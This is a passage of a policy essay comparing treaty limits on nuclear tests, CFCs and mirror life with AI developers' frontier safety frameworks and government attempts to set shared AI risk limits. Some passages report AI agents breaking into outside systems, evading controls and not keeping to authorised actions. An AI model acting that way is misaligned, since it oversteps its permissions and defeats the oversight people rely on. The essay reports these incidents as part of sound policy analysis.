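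These endorsements are weaker evidence about the danger than one might expect from their number. The WHO document relies heavily on the 2024 analysis, which two of the working group's four co-chairs signed. Nobody can directly test how mirror bacteria would spread without creating them. But the agreement across rival countries is evidence that scientists there would accept the limit.

The firmest official step so far is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, which forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms at home or abroad. Institutions that take federal money for the life sciences must also report any such work they do with other funding. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work in a federally funded project can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up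 to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. A company that needs no federal money would lose nothing under the policy, and according to its text, stopping privately funded work will require further legislation.

No binding global ban on mirror organisms exists, and scientists disagree about where one should begin. Banning only the finished organism might come too late, because many laboratories could have the parts by then, but banning every mirror molecule would stop useful medical research. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) summarises a British expert roundtable whose participants wanted regulators to distinguish individual components from anything that can reproduce itself. At a panel reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva foundation, favoured a few narrow red lines over a sweeping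 global framework.

Countries may have time to agree on a limit for mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports expert estimates that it will be 10 to 30 years before anyone could create it, and knows of no group now trying. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which the United States had used before diplomats began to negotiate. Later treaties limited their spread but did not fully prevent it.

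### Conditions that recur

Countries agreed most readily when they had to give up little. The nuclear powers could test underground, refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and biologists can make mirror molecules without creating mirror bacteria. The Montreal Protocol also restricts methyl bromide, a pesticide for which farmers had no equally good replacement. Rich countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions covering more than a third of its earlier consumption. The limit was looser than the one on CFCs, even though the treaty and its members were the same. Fossil fuels are far harder to replace than CFCs or methyl bromide.

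It also helps if outsiders can detect a breach. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and a biological weapons programme leaves little trace in the air. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest such programme in history. Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992. But being able to detect breaches does not guarantee agreement. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, and its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

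Penalties for countries that stayed out helped in two of the successful cases. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no such penalties. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target. The test ban worked without penalties because its three original members carried out most of the world's tests. Covering most of the activity would not be enough for mirror life, because one laboratory outside an agreement could undo it.

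Having only a few decisive players helps but is not essential, since countries have agreed on aviation standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, which has 193 member states. Visible harm also helped. Radioactive fallout in milk and the ozone hole persuaded people in a way that forecasts had not. Scientists who oppose creating mirror life have won wide support without such an event, though so far from people who have little to gain by building it.

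Countries did not need to agree on acceptable risk before they agreed on a limit. Only the aviation engineers had a probability to work from, which they derived from decades of crashes. In the other cases, negotiators limited something they could observe, such as atmospheric nuclear tests or tonnes of CFCs, and governments with different attitudes to risk could accept the same rule for different reasons. The 2°C goal is less useful as a rule because no single country controls the temperature. Similarly, groups in laboratory experiments on threshold uncertainty proposed ambitious totals and then contributed too little.

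### Why a few treaties prove no general rule

There are only five main cases and about as many conditions that might explain agreement, so several explanations fit equally well. The Montreal Protocol had cheap substitutes, trade penalties, money for poor countries and a powerful member that would gain by acting alone. These conditions cannot be tested separately to see which mattered. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries' early cuts in CFCs were about what each would have made in its own interest. If so, the treaty deserves less credit than it usually receives.

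Some of the conditions that make agreement possible may also result from it. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, stopped researching substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed in 1986, when it expected international limits. Someone looking at the market in 1983 might have concluded that a treaty was impossible because no affordable substitute existed.

Famous successes are also unrepresentative of treaties in general. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of treaties' effects in 2022 and found that, outside trade and finance, treaties had mostly failed to achieve their intended effects. Treaties with means of enforcement did better, but countries may include enforcement only in treaties they already intend to keep. The review also omits negotiations that collapsed before producing a treaty.

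The successful treaties also dealt with harms that people could survive and measure. Governments tightened the ozone limits after seeing more damage, and regulators rewrote aviation rules after crashes. A limit on mirror life would have to work before the first disaster, and it is untested because no laboratory has yet been both able and willing to build the organism.

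## How AI developers set and apply their own risk limits

No one can make mirror bacteria yet, but several companies can build more powerful AI and are competing to do so. No treaty limits the risk they may take, and the first laws mostly leave large developers to write their own limits. These written limits, and what the companies did in 2026, are the main evidence of how much risk they accept.

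### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each organisation to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each also promised to explain how it chose its thresholds and to take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. Each agreed not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

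The commitments were voluntary, and they let companies define their thresholds by estimates of risk, by what a model can do, or by which safeguards protect it. A company could therefore keep its commitments without stating how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the risk became intolerable.

### Three thresholds compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all chose thresholds based mainly on capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the work they do for people, and one for AI that automates research. None covers cyberattacks, which caused OpenAI the most trouble in 2026.

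OpenAI has two levels for each danger it tracks. A "High" model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a "Critical" one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" (quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explains what "Critical" means for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* gives Google's 2025 wording for cyberattacks.

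| Developer | Danger | What the model can do at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, "Critical" level | Find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step" |
| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks | Help with major attacks, with "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" |

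Only Google's wording contains a number, a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. That is easier to test than "significantly" or "many", but it doesn't measure how many more attacks would follow or how much damage they would do. Google also sets an earlier warning level, and reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed it.

The explanations that developers promised in Seoul give little detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not explain how it defined its thresholds, and that the framework with critical capability levels attributes those levels to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

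### What a capability threshold leaves unstated

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. It might forbid a company to release a model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold instead identifies an ability that triggers safeguards. To get from the ability to the chance of harm, one also has to know how many people would misuse it, how many would get past the safeguards and how many of those would succeed:

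yearly chance of an attack ≈ attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share of those that succeed.

Suppose two companies' models have crossed the same threshold for biological weapons. At the first company, 100 groups a year try to misuse the model, 1% of them get past the safeguards and 1% of those succeed, so the chance of an attack is about 1% a year. At the second, 10 groups a year try, 0.1% get past the safeguards and 0.1% of those succeed, so the chance is about 1 in 100,000. Both companies could truthfully report that they had reached the threshold and added strong safeguards, though one would be accepting a thousand times as much risk as the other.

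Anthropic has found it hard to tell whether its models have reached its capability thresholds. Such thresholds should be easier to apply, because a company can test a model's abilities before releasing it, and several of the successful treaties also limited something that people could observe. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Passing does not show that the risk is high, but it means Anthropic can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

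The threshold for automated research has been even harder to define. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, which would mean an 81-fold increase in effective computing power each year if the normal increase is ninefold. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July to exclude cases where AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Both changes may be sensible, but a limit is weaker if the company can redefine it as its models approach it.

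### How evaluators scored the frameworks

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025. That month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria. The evaluators, who worked at SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

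Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it would accept. To score well, a company had to state a probability and severity of harm. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Stelling and colleagues say that without a stated tolerance, outsiders have trouble judging whether a company's safeguards are strict enough and may not notice if it later relaxes its standards.

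The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear regulators had decades of accidents to learn from, and the evaluators accept that a young industry may score worse. They also took their criteria from an earlier proposal that one of them helped write. But companies could improve without inventing new practices. One that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54% overall, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance. In that area, no competitor offers a good example to copy.

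The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it. Outsiders can see from a framework what a company has told the public to expect, and can notice if it later retreats. They learn much less about daily practice unless the company reports its own lapses. Anthropic (2026) includes one such report from October 2024. A round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make a dangerous model look weaker than it was. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders could not independently check this.

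Anthropic's current policy provides for an outside review about once a year that covers only whether the company followed its procedures. Outside experts must review its risk reports only if a model passes the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for a review.

### Can developers estimate the probability?

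Developers have a reasonable excuse for not putting numbers on risk. The usual way to estimate a reactor's danger is to combine the chances of smaller failures, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this works only when people can list the important failures in advance. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI system, because it can do so many things in so many settings, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those are.

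In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the danger depends on what developers and governments do. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and replies that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". The phrase "very small" is too vague to show whether they disagree about how dangerous AI is or about how small a risk has to be to be acceptable.

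The danger from a reactor, like that from an AI system, depends on how people build and run it, but engineers still estimate the risk of a particular design with particular safeguards. When the Health and Safety Executive published its reactor estimate in 1988, it admitted that the true figure might be ten times higher. AI developers could also publish a wide range, though a poorly founded estimate might give false comfort.

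A company can declare that a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would be too much before it has estimated the risk from its models. Adrian Kent recommended setting the limit first for collider experiments, so that nobody could choose it to suit the result. A company that releases a model accepts whatever risk the model carries, whether or not it has named a figure. Anthropic's policy also requires the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which it can hardly do without a rough idea of how large those risks are.

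### How marginal risk can raise the limit

A company can limit marginal risk, the risk its product adds to a chosen baseline such as products already on the market, rather than total risk. If a rival's model already helps criminals in some way, a second model that helps them in the same way may add little danger. Withholding the second model would then protect few people and deprive other customers of its benefits.

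A limit on added risk may not cap total risk, because the baseline can move. Suppose that AI products on the market carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year. Three companies take turns releasing models, and each releases one only if it raises the total risk by no more than a tenth. The first release raises the risk to 1.1 in 1,000. The second company takes that as its baseline and raises the risk to 1.21 in 1,000.

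| Number of releases | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| 12 | 3.1 in 1,000 |
| 24 | 9.8 in 1,000 |

If each company releases four models a year, the risk rises almost tenfold in two years without any of them breaking the rule. If they had kept the original baseline, the second release would have broken it.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also warns that new safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management, in which an organisation decides how much risk to accept before analysing a hazard. Measuring risk against competitors seems to have this effect, because rivals can change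 the criterion after a company has adopted it.

In its policy, Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Each company can call its rivals' risks unavoidable, even though the companies could avoid them by acting together. The argument is also weaker for loss of control than for terrorism. A terrorist may gain less from one company's product when a rival's is available, but a rival's carelessness does not make the company less likely to lose control of its own system.

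Anthropic requires itself to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' if it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has included a related provision allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

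### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models unless it had safeguards that kept the risk at acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. It then replaced that promise with a list of what it plans to do regardless of other companies and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take, but which it no longer promises to take alone.

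Anthropic's reason comes from the models of a race. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses influence. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to plan for. It also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of proving that a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the protections it had in mind for later models might be impossible for one company to provide.

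Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained that risk, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

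These conditions resemble the coordination problem in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where each firm would stop if the other did. But neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, when Anthropic would lose most by stopping and the danger might be greatest. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

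GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, says it is better to admit such limits than to retain promises a company will not honour. It welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

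OpenAI had to apply its framework's highest threshold before it had finished revising the framework. Over the summer of 2026, several companies reported that models under test had done things their developers had not intended, including breaking into outside systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

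OpenAI then slowed down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives both the incident involving the company's own models and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and began rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The threshold therefore contributed to OpenAI's decision to accept a delay and extra computing, although it is hard to tell how much the threshold would have achieved without the incident.

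On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first "Critical" model, and two days later it began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra. According to the launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a "Critical" rating requires the company to add safeguards rather than stop. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that resembles Britain's rule of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. British operators, however, also face a regulator who can disagree about what is sufficient, and a ceiling on the risk that remains.

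Two months later, OpenAI began selling a model with the kind of ability it had blocked in the public version of Astra. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November a few vetted customers received the model, which can find security flaws and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone approved for its most advanced security work. Its researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla then began to fix them. Defenders may gain more from such a tool than attackers do while access stays restricted. OpenAI has not published what probability of a leak, or of misuse by a vetted customer, it was willing to accept.

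### Pauses that no threshold required

In September OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after another of its agents had evaded controls. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Capability thresholds do not measure this kind of fault in behaviour, which a weaker model could have and a stronger one might not.

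OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still presented GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of restraint. It said that OpenAI holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers. Outsiders could in principle check these specific rules, but the post does not give a level of risk at which OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra.

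Anthropic also slowed down, nine months after withdrawing its pledge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company also delayed early training of its next model from November to January, giving it six extra weeks to move staff to safety work and better protect its models against theft. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* adds that Anthropic will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied.

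Amodei called the training delay a proactive step and said that no particular safety risk had caused it, so the policy does not seem to have required it. The six-week pause shows that critics were wrong to read the February rewrite as proof that Anthropic would never again slow down alone. But the company can end the pause whenever it likes. It had gone public on 19 November, and Amodei acknowledged that the delays were costly.

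The pauses are stronger evidence than the frameworks that both companies will give up some speed for safety, because a delay costs more money than a document. But they are weak evidence of how much risk either company accepts. A company might pause because it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, because it fears another embarrassing incident, or because it expects regulators to act if it does not. Its competitors cannot tell which, so they have little basis for predicting when it will resume.

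## Attempts to set shared limits on AI risk

When one AI company pauses, its competitors can carry on, so governments, executives and employees have also tried to set limits for several developers at once. A shared limit is most useful if it specifies how much risk is too much, binds everyone able to exceed it and lets outsiders check compliance. No arrangement in force in early December 2026 met all three conditions.

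| Attempt | Level of risk it states | Whom it binds | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | None; each company sets its own criteria | Companies offering the most capable models in the EU | European Commission |
| California and New York laws | A severity of harm, but no probability | Large developers (in New York, from January 2027) | State officials, mainly using companies' reports |
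| White House accord | None | Nobody, legally | Auditors hired by the companies |
| US–China understandings | None | Nobody, legally | Nobody yet |
| Call for AI red lines | Bans on particular uses and abilities | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

### How Europe asks companies to define acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations are presumed to belong to this group. The company behind such a model must report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and assess and reduce its dangers, but the Act doesn't specify how much danger may remain.

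A code of practice published in July 2025 leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. For every systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company then explains why its safeguards make the risk at a given tier acceptable, leaving a margin for mistakes in its tests. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company should not go ahead with the model.

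The code allows companies to include probability estimates in their tiers but doesn't require it. It therefore lets them accept very different levels of risk, just as their own capability thresholds do.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act binds companies whether they sign or not. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order companies to withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore reject a company's view of what risk is acceptable, as a British safety inspector can. If it did this often, its decisions might gradually create a common limit, but it has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to tell.

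The Act covers models that companies put on the European market. If a developer kept a model out of Europe, Europeans would still be exposed to any global catastrophe it caused.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", whereas Britain's guideline for industrial accidents of that size limits how often they may happen.

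The law makes a voluntary framework enforceable, because a company that breaks its own published rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company can rewrite those rules if it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned them from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI.

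The federal government has tried to stop some states from following. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, written by a Republican, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants to allow stricter state laws. She may have to proceed without her Republican co-author, who had not accepted her changes when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

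Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a law from January but probably cannot override a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each house. If every member voted, an override would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto makes this a good moment for light rules that address the main worries without holding back innovation.

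### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
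- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its test is whether a company's controls work "as intended", but it does not specify what they should achieve. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedures perfectly without learning whether the remaining danger was one in a hundred or one in a million. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. The companies are to develop standards together.

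Some deadlines came out of a meeting between officials and the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire its auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has met its commitments, though there is no stated penalty for missing one.

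The accord's signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, in a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is considering whether to make incident reports mandatory. It has 120 days from 4 October to report, or until about the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

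An earlier federal scheme is harder to judge from outside. In June Trump ordered a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. Officials finished it by August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they would not comment on whether they would publish it. In September a coalition was still asking for the text. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs it to write its own rules. Without the text, the public cannot know what limit, if any, the framework sets.

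### The United States and China

When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs. They still agreed on two modest steps: a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing these steps in nearly the same words. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to reveal.

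The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would need a threshold for what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. But each government would first need to make its own companies report such events, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to share. The United States does not yet have a federal law requiring these reports, so the channel depends partly on the domestic dispute over regulation.

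Before the November meeting between Trump and Xi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI.

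His wording covers two different rules. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Nobody can therefore settle which version the leaders meant. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

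Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after returning from Shenzhen. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. In Frudd's report of the visit, *Bessent* (2026), Trump says that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He gave no figure for the risk he would accept to avoid that loss.

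China describes AI safety as a global public good that a few countries should not control. It proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi, in Shenzhen, again called for AI to remain under human control. China's position sounds more cautious than Trump's, but it sets no level of risk at which Chinese companies would have to stop. China also has reason to prefer safety talks to an agreed halt. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and a halt could preserve the American lead.

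### Red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to create ways to enforce the agreement. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission.

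A ban like this avoids the argument over acceptable probabilities, as the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere did. But while an atmospheric explosion is unmistakable, a company may not know that a model can copy itself until it has built and tested it. Someone still has to decide how close to the banned capability a developer may go.

Less than a month before the deadline, the unwritten military understanding between Trump and Xi was the closest the two leading AI powers had come to agreeing on a red line.

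### Proposals to slow down together

Alarm grew among people who build AI in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that almost nobody would accept such a risk from an aeroplane, a drug or a reactor.

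In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies called for developers to slow down together. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made his own case on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate on the same aim. The Indian news agency ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, reported that Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

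These endorsements carry limited weight because the step two companies promised to take does not slow anyone down. Evaluators might make a later agreement possible by showing each company whether its rivals are holding back. But the essay did not specify a speed limit or a risk that would trigger one. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also break competition law unless a government permits the agreement.

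Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to his own company's decision to hold back a model (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His example shows that a company can act on a danger it recognises, but this does not help if another company fails to recognise one, as in the unilateralist's curse. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, sounded less confident in November, when he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence far more capable than they are.

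Trump's objection was mainly about China. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China take the lead. He therefore disagreed with Amodei about both how dangerous AI was and how much harm slowing down would do, and an American slowdown would have done more harm if China had not matched it.

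Others want to go further than Amodei. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. A September poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but it did not measure how much they would give up to slow it.

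### One global limit

People who want a single world limit point out that a strict national limit gives a country little protection from a global catastrophe if another country's limit is loose.

No institution could impose a shared limit on AI risk on the United States or China, and both have much to gain from refusing one. Trump told world leaders that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Countries might also agree only to a limit loose enough for the most reluctant of them to accept, and then treat it as proof that anything below it was safe.

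Supporters can answer that a global limit does not need a global government. Trump himself says that no country apart from China is close to the United States in AI, so a rule both countries accepted would cover most of the danger for now. It would cover less as computing became cheaper and more countries caught up, so the argument for a global limit is also an argument for agreeing on one soon.

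### National limits with mutual checks

A less ambitious plan would let each country choose its own limit and let other countries check its compliance. Shared testing methods and the incident channel between the United States and China could be the first two parts of such a system. Countries would only need to know what the others were doing, without having to agree on how much risk to accept for a given gain in wealth.

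But a limit that inspectors can check may still allow a lot of risk. If China could confirm that American companies were running a 5% risk, people in China would know more about the danger but would be no safer. Inspectors may also learn secrets that help their own country's companies. Triolo expects the incident channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

A country can make its own restraint depend on what it sees, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's race models. Some checks also reveal little about how a model works. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which inspectors could count without looking at the software. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas data-centre companies to verify where its chips are. But they also report that the American government suspects one of Nvidia's large customers in Singapore of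 helping restricted chips reach China, which is a reason to doubt such checks.

### Several competing regimes

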